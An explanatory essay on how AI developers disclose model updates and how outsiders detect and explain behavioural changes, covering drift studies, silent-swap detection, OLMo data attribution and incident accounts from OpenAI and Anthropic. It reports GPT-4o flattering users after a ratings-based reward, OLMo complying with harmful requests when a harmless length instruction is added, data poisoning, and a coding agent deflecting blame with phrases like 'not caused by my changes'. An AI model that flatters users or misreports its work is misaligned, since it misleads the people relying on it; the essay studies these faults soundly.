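Counting headings would also be misleading. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks edits to companies' documents, Anthropic added a section called "Changelog" to its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. The entry recorded a revision to the passage on one evaluation, not a change to the model.

A system card can nevertheless reveal something that testers might never discover. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, and had stated in the system card that the restriction would not be visible to users. The model still answered, but Anthropic's interventions made its help less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Without the card, a researcher testing Fable 5 on such work could easily have mistaken the restriction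 for a lack of ability. Anthropic later decided to make the restriction visible.

### The reasons for secrecy

Developers most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same standard answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this answer even when asked for its largest public datasets, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

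The commercial argument for withholding training details has some force, because much of the cost of a model goes on finding out what works. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million spent searching for good training settings, as much as it spent on the final pretraining run. A competitor who learned the settings could skip the search. Google also argues that facts that are harmless alone can be revealing when combined. If it published the amount of computing power it used, it says, a competitor could combine that figure with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data to work out more of its method.

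IBM met all 34 resource indicators, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. This is weak evidence that the largest developers could do the same with little commercial harm. IBM's $10 million model presumably contains fewer secrets worth copying than OpenAI's or Google's flagship, and IBM's customers are mostly businesses, which have more reason than the average ChatGPT user to ask how a model was made.

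Developers also cite security. Google warns that disclosing the sources of its training data would help with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where a developer will collect it, hoping to alter the model's behaviour. Disclosing details of safety training carries a similar risk, because someone who knew which harmful requests a developer had used as examples could look for wordings that the examples did not cover. Anthropic defended its restriction on Fable 5 by arguing that enforcing it through safeguards avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. Hiding such a restriction helps the developer because people who don't know they have triggered it have less reason to reword their requests.

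Wan and colleagues suggest less admirable motives for withholding information. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a model's risks could also help customers who later sue. These motives may explain some of the withholding, but the stated reasons could still be true.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave a different reason for withholding details in an August 2024 comment quoted by Willison (2024). He wrote that training a model can be "more discovery than invention", and worried that describing the differences between models would give "false confidence with a shallow story". OpenAI likewise admitted in its release notes for that month that these differences were hard to measure.

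An incomplete release note can mislead users. If a note mentions only better coding and fewer refusals, a hospital that uses the model to summarise letters might assume its summaries haven't changed and skip its usual tests, even if the developer never checked summaries. With no note, the hospital might have been more careful. An incomplete list of causes can mislead too. If the developer mentions only a new reward signal, users may blame it for every difference they notice.

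### Proposals for better change logs

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has proposed that developers publish a task-by-task change log with each major model, according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Proposes AI Model 'Changelog' for Task-Level Performance Tracking* (2026). The log would list the tasks the new model does better than its predecessor and those it does worse or no longer does properly. This would expose losses that a higher average conceals, as with the stroke system. It would also partly address Sanders's point, because a table of measured results shows which tasks the developer checked, so the hospital could see that summaries were missing. The main weakness is that developers would choose the tasks, and they have little commercial reason to look for tasks their new model does worse.

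TAIRC, a small nonprofit, proposes a different record in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*. In its example, a public agency tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. Without a record of versions, neither the agency nor anyone else who relied on Friday's result can tell whether the developer changed something, the test was faulty or the difference was due to chance.

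TAIRC wants developers to publish enough for users to tell what changed, the intended scope of the change, whether it may affect earlier evaluations, and when to retest. It also wants users to be able to find a stable replacement where one exists. It accepts that developers have legitimate secrets and does not ask for weights, private training data or details that attackers could exploit. It also concedes that even a complete release note can't reveal every effect of an update.

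Mollick's log would help a user decide whether to adopt a new model, and TAIRC's record would help a researcher decide which findings to recheck, but neither would necessarily explain why a model's behaviour changed. For example, a developer could describe the intended scope of an update as "a friendlier tone" without revealing that it had started rewarding the model for answers that users liked.

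### A coarse list instead of a recipe

Developers could disclose broadly what changed in an update without publishing their whole method. For example, they could say that they kept the same base model and system prompt, used more medical examples in post-training, and added a reward signal based on users' ratings. The full method would also include the examples themselves, the weight of each reward signal and the settings of the training run.

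Most of the security argument does not apply to the coarse list. To plant text in a developer's training data, an attacker needs to know where the developer collects it, and he can't learn that from "more medical examples". Companies already publish outlines of more sensitive matters. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, described their protections against model theft in enough detail to meet that indicator, and Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level reduces security little or not at all. An exception might be a safeguard that the developer has weakened or not yet repaired, which it could reasonably keep private until it fixes the problem.

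Developers still have some competitive reason to withhold details. They publish test results with most major releases, so if they also listed their changes, a rival could compare the list with the scores and guess which changes had helped. When an update combines ten changes, the rival would have as much trouble as anyone else telling which ones mattered, but unlike most academics, it has the resources to try the promising ones in its own training runs. A developer that has found a new training method therefore has a good reason to delay disclosing it, but much less reason to hide a routine addition of data or a familiar kind of reward signal.

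Sanders's objection is different because it gets stronger as the list gets shorter. But it applies mainly to claims about how a model's behaviour has changed. A developer can still report what it did and say that it has not measured the effects.

A bigger problem is that a coarse list may be incomplete. If a developer lists only what it considers the main changes, outside researchers can't assume that everything else stayed the same, and they need that assumption to apply an old finding to the new model. A standard form would work better than a free-form note. It would list each part of the system, such as pretraining data, post-training examples, reward signals, system prompt, tools, safety classifiers and serving software, and the developer would mark each one "changed", "unchanged" or "undisclosed".

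An entry reading "Reward signals unchanged" would help a researcher who had traced a fault to a reward signal, but be of almost no use to a competitor. The same is true of a statement that the developer had not trained on scenarios like those in a published safety test, which would rule out narrow training. Entries marked "undisclosed" would also be useful, because they would show readers where they still had no grounds for confidence.

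## What outsiders can find out by testing

Without such a form, outside researchers must rely mostly on behaviour. They can put the same questions to a closed model at different times and look for changes in the answers. They can also experiment on a model whose developer has published the training record, where they can trace a behaviour to a stage of training or even to particular examples.

### The prime-number test

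*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), the best-known study of a closed model over time, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI was serving both versions of each model under dated names, so the researchers could test them side by side.

A sharp fall in GPT-4's score on a prime-number test did not necessarily mean that it had become worse at recognising primes. In the first version of the study, it answered correctly for 97.6 per cent of 500 numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could have scored 100 per cent by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic.

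The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same four snapshots on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). The March GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed. Even when the March GPT-4 appeared to reason, it listed the possible divisors and then, without dividing by any of them, stated that none worked.

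Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, models acquire capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, while developers regularly adjust behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. A sudden change between two updates is therefore more likely to be a change in behaviour than in capability. This matters to anyone relying on an old finding, because a different prompt may bring back the old behaviour but cannot restore a lost capability.

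Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test. They also compared a plain question with one that told the model to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting:

| Version | Plain question | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

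These figures support only part of the reply. The June GPT-4 called almost 99 per cent of the numbers composite, so its score of 51 per cent is about what it would have got by giving the same answer every time. But the March version scored 84 per cent, above the 50 per cent it would have got by calling every number prime.

The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't identify a composite from its last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84 per cent. GPT-4's score alone is therefore no evidence that it could do anything harder, though this doesn't prove that it used the shortcut. When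 Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers closely, they found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

The comparison of prompts explains part of the fall. In March, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24 points. In June the instruction made no difference, because the model did not follow it and gave a one-word answer. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-4 also stopped writing out its working on a task that did not call for a yes or no, which was to count the "happy" numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Accuracy on this task fell from 83.6 per cent to 35.2 per cent.

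The researchers could show that GPT-4 no longer followed a particular instruction, but not what OpenAI had done to cause this. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that one version might have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and another on more questions about composites. Outsiders could vary the prompt but not the training, so they could not check this guess.

The study's coding test had a different weakness. It checked whether GPT-4's whole answer would run as a program. By June the model had begun to add text around the code, so the drop in its score did not show that the code itself was worse.

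### Tracking a model for 18 months

A longer series of tests can show when a change happened. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked four GPT models over 18 months to predict materials' bandgaps from their chemical formulas. A material's bandgap affects how well it conducts electricity. The researchers used the same prompts and materials each time and measured the typical size of the errors.

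The largest departure they report from a model's average error was 9 per cent for GPT-4, 13 per cent for a GPT model they had fine-tuned for the task, 19 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 43 per cent for GPT-4o. They trace the GPT-4o figure to a change in OpenAI's service on 20 November 2024, which shifted the error by nearly half a unit in a day. They call the update undocumented, but "unexplained" would be more accurate, because they cite OpenAI as their source for it. Moving an alias to a new snapshot would produce a jump of this kind.

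Knowing the date of the jump narrows the possible causes to whatever changed that day. The cause could still be the data, the reward signals or the serving software, and Venugopal and colleagues do not explain why the updated model predicted bandgaps differently.

The smaller variations are harder to interpret, because a model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured this by asking eight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then asking again. On average, two lists from the most consistent model had 96 per cent of their items in common, compared with 39 per cent for the least consistent. Venugopal and colleagues reduced the effect of chance by asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer. Even so, some of the 9 per cent variation in GPT-4 could be chance.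 Repeating the whole test several times on one day would show how much variation to expect from an unchanged model.

### When the old model is gone

Sarkar's study also shows how quickly a comparison can become impossible. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the hosting service had withdrawn four of the eight models in the ranking and ten of the 15 that the study names. These were open models on a single commercial service, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere. Someone could still run a withdrawn open model from a downloaded copy, but Sarkar could not verify which weights the service used, so the copy might not match the model in the study. Outsiders don't have that option when a developer withdraws a closed model. Sarkar reports that Johnson and Obradovich could not resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

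The withdrawals prevented Sarkar from checking a possible mistake. An earlier version of the study had described models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the test program was at fault, because it timed out after 60 seconds and some models reason for longer than that before answering. By then the service had retired the models, so Sarkar could not determine what had gone wrong and retracted the claim.

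Much of the other analysis survived because Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs and could analyse them again. Other researchers who test hosted models would benefit from saving raw outputs and recording the date of every run. But saved outputs cover only the prompts that researchers ran at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor needed new answers from the March GPT-4, and could get them only because OpenAI was still serving it. A promise to preserve a retired model's weights would help in such a case only if outsiders could also query the model.

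### How a test can detect a silent swap

Researchers can use statistical tests to check whether a provider has replaced a model without announcing it or changing its name. A researcher collects one sample of outputs as a reference and another later, then compares the text to calculate whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same model. Another option is to rerun an ordinary benchmark every day, but this is expensive, and two different models can get the same score.

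*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this idea to companies that host Meta's open Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could generate the reference sample themselves. In summer 2024, the outputs of 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) did not match those of Meta's weights. Reasons for a mismatch include fine-tuning, watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money).

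With a closed model, the researcher has to collect the reference sample before the model changes. *You've Changed* (2025), which compares statistical features of a model's writing, notes that the model may also change during collection. The sample would then contain text from two models.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper test that looks only at the first word or word fragment of each answer. It depends on finding prompts for which the model wavers between two first words. Suppose a prompt leads to either "red" or "blue". The model gives each word a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, τ. If the score for "red" is higher by Δ, the probability of "red" is:

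p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

When the scores are equal, Δ is 0 and p is 0.5 at any temperature. If a small update to the weights raises Δ to 0.01, p becomes 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, and detecting the difference would take more than 100,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 0.99995, so "blue" almost never appears and a few answers are enough to detect the change.

A low temperature helps reveal a small update only if the two candidate words are almost tied. Chauvin and colleagues derive a squared signal-to-noise ratio of p(1 − p)d²/τ², where p is the probability of one of the words, τ is the temperature, and d reflects how strongly the update moves the gap between the words' scores. At a tie, p(1 − p) is a quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one word is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than τ², so the ratio falls to zero and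 a small update becomes undetectable. Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that behaved like ties, although exact ties ought to be extremely rare. They attribute this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to slight variations between runs on the provider's machines.

To set up the test, the researcher sends the model many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature, and keeps five that produced more than one first word. She then sends each of these prompts 50 times and saves the answers as a reference. To check for a change later, she sends each prompt three more times and calculates the distance between the new answers and the reference.

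If the reference for one prompt was half "red" and half "blue" and all three new answers are "red", the distance is half the sum of the differences in frequency:

½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5

Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence that the model has changed, because an unchanged model would give them a quarter of the time. But it would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, since (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024.

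In laboratory trials, Chauvin and colleagues altered nine open models in known ways and measured how well the test separated altered copies from originals. The test scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best existing test that also used only a model's text output scored 0.61 at the same cost. The new test scored 0.87 on models that had received a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

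They then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirms one of them in its changelog. On 29 January, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may have been similar swaps. The researchers tested only inexpensive endpoints, so the results don't show how often OpenAI or Anthropic changes its flagship models.

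For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), four of the same researchers monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, using the probabilities that some providers return with each answer. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights does not ensure that a hosting company will keep serving the same model. The researchers also asked some of the providers about earlier changes but got little explanation. Two, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details.

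When a test like this raises an alarm, a researcher knows to repeat her own experiment. Her old finding may still hold, because a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that make no practical difference. If months pass without an alarm, she has some reason to think the finding still holds. This may be the more valuable use, since a provider's silence alone doesn't give her that reason.

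### Experimenting with an open training record

To learn what causes a behaviour, outsiders need a model whose training they can inspect and repeat. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known example. The institute publishes the training data, the code and many intermediate snapshots as well as the final weights.

The snapshots let a researcher test a model at several points in its training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the version with 7 billion parameters scored 23.5 on mathematics after the main stage of pretraining. After midtraining, a stage of about 100 billion more tokens that made up less than 2 per cent of the total, it scored 59.8. The score then fell to 54.4 after a further stage that prepared the model for long documents. An outsider with only the last snapshot would not know that most of the ability appeared so late, or that some of it was then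 lost.

Finding the training stage where a change appeared doesn't fully explain the change, because a new stage may bring new data, a new method and new settings together. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares OLMo 2 snapshots in this way and warns that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes several post-training branches of Olmo 3 that start from the same base model, including one that skips the usual two earlier stages and goes straight to reinforcement learning. A researcher can compare these branches to see whether a behaviour depends on a stage that one of them lacks.

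She can also repeat part of the training with one thing changed, the ablation that outsiders cannot perform on a closed model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training from the published scripts, changing the code only to save the intermediate snapshots and to remove a timestamp from a folder name.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used this access to trace a fault in OLMo 2 to its training examples. The model normally refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They tested 120 such requests, 100 times each, on snapshots of the model from before and after preference training. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The earlier snapshot almost never complied and the later one complied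 7.63 per cent of the time, so the fault had appeared during this stage.

There were 378,341 pairs, too many to read. To find the responsible ones, the researchers used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer, which gave a list of numbers representing a direction from refusing towards complying. For each training pair, they also subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, then ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with the accepted answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected answer refusing it. The mislabelling was unintentional. Software had collected the answers from 20 models, and GPT-4o had graded them.

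A high rank shows only a resemblance, so the researchers also retrained the model on altered data:

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Removed 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Reversed the labels on 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Reversed the labels on the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Removing pairs gave more convincing evidence than reversing their labels. Removing the top-ranked pairs eliminated more than half the harmful answers without lowering the model's score in mathematics, while removing random pairs had little effect. Reversing labels had a larger effect, but part of it came from reversing any labels, since even random reversals reduced the rate to about 5 per cent. Some harmful answers remained in every case, so the 30,000 pairs were a major cause of the fault but probably not the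 only one.

This is much stronger evidence of a cause than any test of a closed model could provide, but it covers only one behaviour in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri write that OLMo was the only recent, competitive open model that came with the data and snapshots they needed.

### From an open model to a closed one

Outsiders would most like to use such results to explain how closed models behave. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is a good test of whether this works. OpenAI suspected that a reward based on users' ratings had contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o, and many researchers blame preference training in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests that claim by measuring sycophancy in every available snapshot of three fully open models, and notes that the final weights alone would not have been enough to do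 this.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 snapshots from five model lineages and separates two behaviours, deference and capitulation. All the base models, which had not yet been through post-training, already showed deference, in which a claim in the prompt pulls the model's answer towards it. Capitulation, in which the model abandons its answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one.

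A larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), reached a different result. It followed 30 lineages through 741 snapshots and found that both behaviours are usually present before post-training. The stage at which they increased varied with the training data. In Olmo 3 they increased during midtraining, which included examples of instructions, and in Apertus, another open model, they increased during the first stage of post-training. The studies define capitulation somewhat differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. But if the origin of a behaviour varies this much among open models, researchers cannot assume that a closed model resembles any particular one.

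These results also don't rule out OpenAI's reward signal as a cause. If GPT-4o learned to defer to users in pretraining, it presumably had that tendency both before and after the April 2025 update, so the tendency can't by itself explain why the flattery got worse. It could explain why a fairly small change in the rewards had such a large effect. Both accounts are consistent with what is publicly known.

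*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in computer simulations of societies. A simulation that reproduces a social pattern shows one way the pattern could arise, which may not be the way it did arise. The paper quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give the right answers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, an experiment on OLMo can show that mislabelled pairs are enough to make a model comply with harmful requests, but not that they caused a closed model to do the same.

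An explanation from an open model is more useful if it predicts something specific that an outsider can check. Suppose a monitoring test shows that a closed model changed in a particular week, and the new version complies with more harmful requests than the old one. Based on the OLMo result, a researcher could add harmless formatting instructions to the requests. If the new version complies mainly when those instructions are present, mislabelled preference data becomes a more likely cause. If they make no difference, she should look for other causes first. Either result would help her ask a better question of the developer, which, unlike her, can check the preference data.

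## What developers found when they investigated their own models

A developer can search its own preference data, rewards and code to find out why a model changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published three detailed accounts of such investigations, covering an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a series of OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins, and an apparent decline in the quality of Anthropic's programming tool.

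### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

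OpenAI could do all this without knowing the cause. Restoring the old version reversed every change in the update at once, so the improvement showed that something in the update had caused the problem but did not show which part was responsible.

OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May, eight days after the release began. It had intended the update to make better use of users' feedback and saved memories and to add fresher data, among other things. OpenAI did not identify a single cause, but believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Memory had also increased flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

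This is a plausible account, but OpenAI reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, and released it because they seemed to like it.

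That trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, the flattery would have looked like a success in the trial.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI took months to explain why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, used more and more metaphors involving goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but OpenAI did not find this especially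 alarming.

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI found that most of the goblins came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT. The Nerdy style accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the style as without it:

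(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt for the Nerdy style told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might have led it to mention goblins sometimes without any special training. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins were compared with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

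OpenAI did not state how many datasets there were or how large the preference was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the reward were neutral, with an even chance of favouring creatures in each dataset, it would favour them in at least 16 of 21 about once in 75 audits. OpenAI already had a reason to suspect this reward, because goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy style. If it had instead searched dozens of rewards with no particular one in mind, the result would be weak evidence.

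The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests the habit spread partly because the reward made answers mentioning creatures more likely, and some of the model's answers then became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further checks added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspect words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

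OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy style. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without that instruction, so anyone can do a small ablation and see how much of the habit the instruction hides. Outsiders can't remove the reward, and OpenAI did not report retraining a model without it. Its explanation is still better supported than the one for GPT-4o, because measurements from training point to a particular reward.

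The episode also shows how a researcher could misjudge an old finding even when a developer accurately discloses a change. Suppose OpenAI had announced that it was adding a reward for an optional style. A researcher who had studied the vocabulary of ChatGPT's default style might reasonably have assumed that her results still held. When OpenAI retired the optional style, she might have assumed that its effects would disappear from the next model. Both assumptions would have been wrong, because training can spread a behaviour beyond the conditions in which the developer rewarded it.

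### Three faults that looked like one decline

Claude Code uses Anthropic's models to read, edit and run a programmer's code. In early 2026, many programmers complained that Claude failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work (Nolan, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, 2026). Some suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power, which the company denied (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

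Such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, which concerns an exception from August 2025. New serving software had degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, with no change of name. The complaints about Claude Code also had a real basis. On 23 April 2026, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced them to three changes in the harness:

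| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

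Anthropic lowered the default effort from "high" to "medium" because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly worse and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. One user told Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, that they first noticed the new default when quality collapsed, and that they lost about a day's work.

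The bug came from an efficiency measure. The tool normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, but the software kept deleting it at every later turn. As Claude continued working, it had less and less record of its reasons and became forgetful and repetitive.

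The instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and shipped it on 16 April. The Claude Code changelog for that day listed more than 30 other changes, including one to a keyboard shortcut, but omitted this one.

Because the changes affected different people at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March. It quickly confirmed that the API and the serving software were sound, but had trouble distinguishing the early reports from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the faults.

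Finding the bug took more than a week. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic said it was able to identify and fix the problems because users had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

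Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests to find the instruction's effect. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes this as a 3 per cent drop in quality, but one test without a stated margin of error doesn't support such a general claim.

Outside estimates of the damage vary greatly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 per cent fall in the quality of Claude's code. The article also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 per cent of tasks, compared with 50 and 51 per cent for two older Claude models. Veracode's figures therefore do not show a meaningful decline.

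Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models did not cause the reported problems. A researcher who tested the same models through the API during these weeks would therefore have found nothing wrong, even with the change-detection test of Chauvin and colleagues. Her results would have been accurate for the API but unreliable for judging Claude Code.

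### An outsider's analysis of the logs

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, tried to find the cause from outside. In April, she posted a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub with a long statistical report. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude had generated the report. The programmer benvanik (2026) presents what appears to be the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude produced it from his own data.

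The analysis covers 6,852 session logs from 30 January to 1 April. The model read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent.

The analysis in benvanik's report also estimated how much the model had reasoned. In March, Anthropic began leaving the text of the reasoning out of the logs, but each entry still had a signature, a string of characters attached to it. In 7,146 entries with both, signature length closely tracked reasoning length (correlation 0.971). The report used the signatures to estimate that the median length of reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

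The report linked the decline in quality to the removal of reasoning from the logs between 5 and 12 March. Cherny, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. The report's own estimates support him. The median length of the reasoning was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after it disappeared from the logs.

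Cherny suggested that two other changes could have reduced the amount of reasoning. He dated the first, the lower default, to 3 March. The second, adaptive thinking, was introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model vary how long it reasons instead of giving it a fixed budget. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a fall by late February, but it was not among the three causes Anthropic published.

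InfoQ observes that the symptoms in the logs align closely with those three causes, but the dates fit much less well. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, before any of the three changes. The logs end before Anthropic added the instruction to write less and cover only about a week of the bug.

This doesn't prove that adaptive thinking was responsible. The number of files the model read per edit had already fallen much more, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week, before any of the disputed changes. Differences in the work could have caused both falls. Opus 4.6 was also new in early February, so the logs may cover two different models. The amount of work grew too. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the baseline period, compared with nearly 15,000 in the two weeks after 8 March. By then, benvanik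 was running five to ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three.

Another of the report's weaker figures comes from a script that caught evasive phrases such as "not caused by my changes" and kept the model from stopping work each time. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but benvanik had written it in response to such phrases, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script was not yet running.

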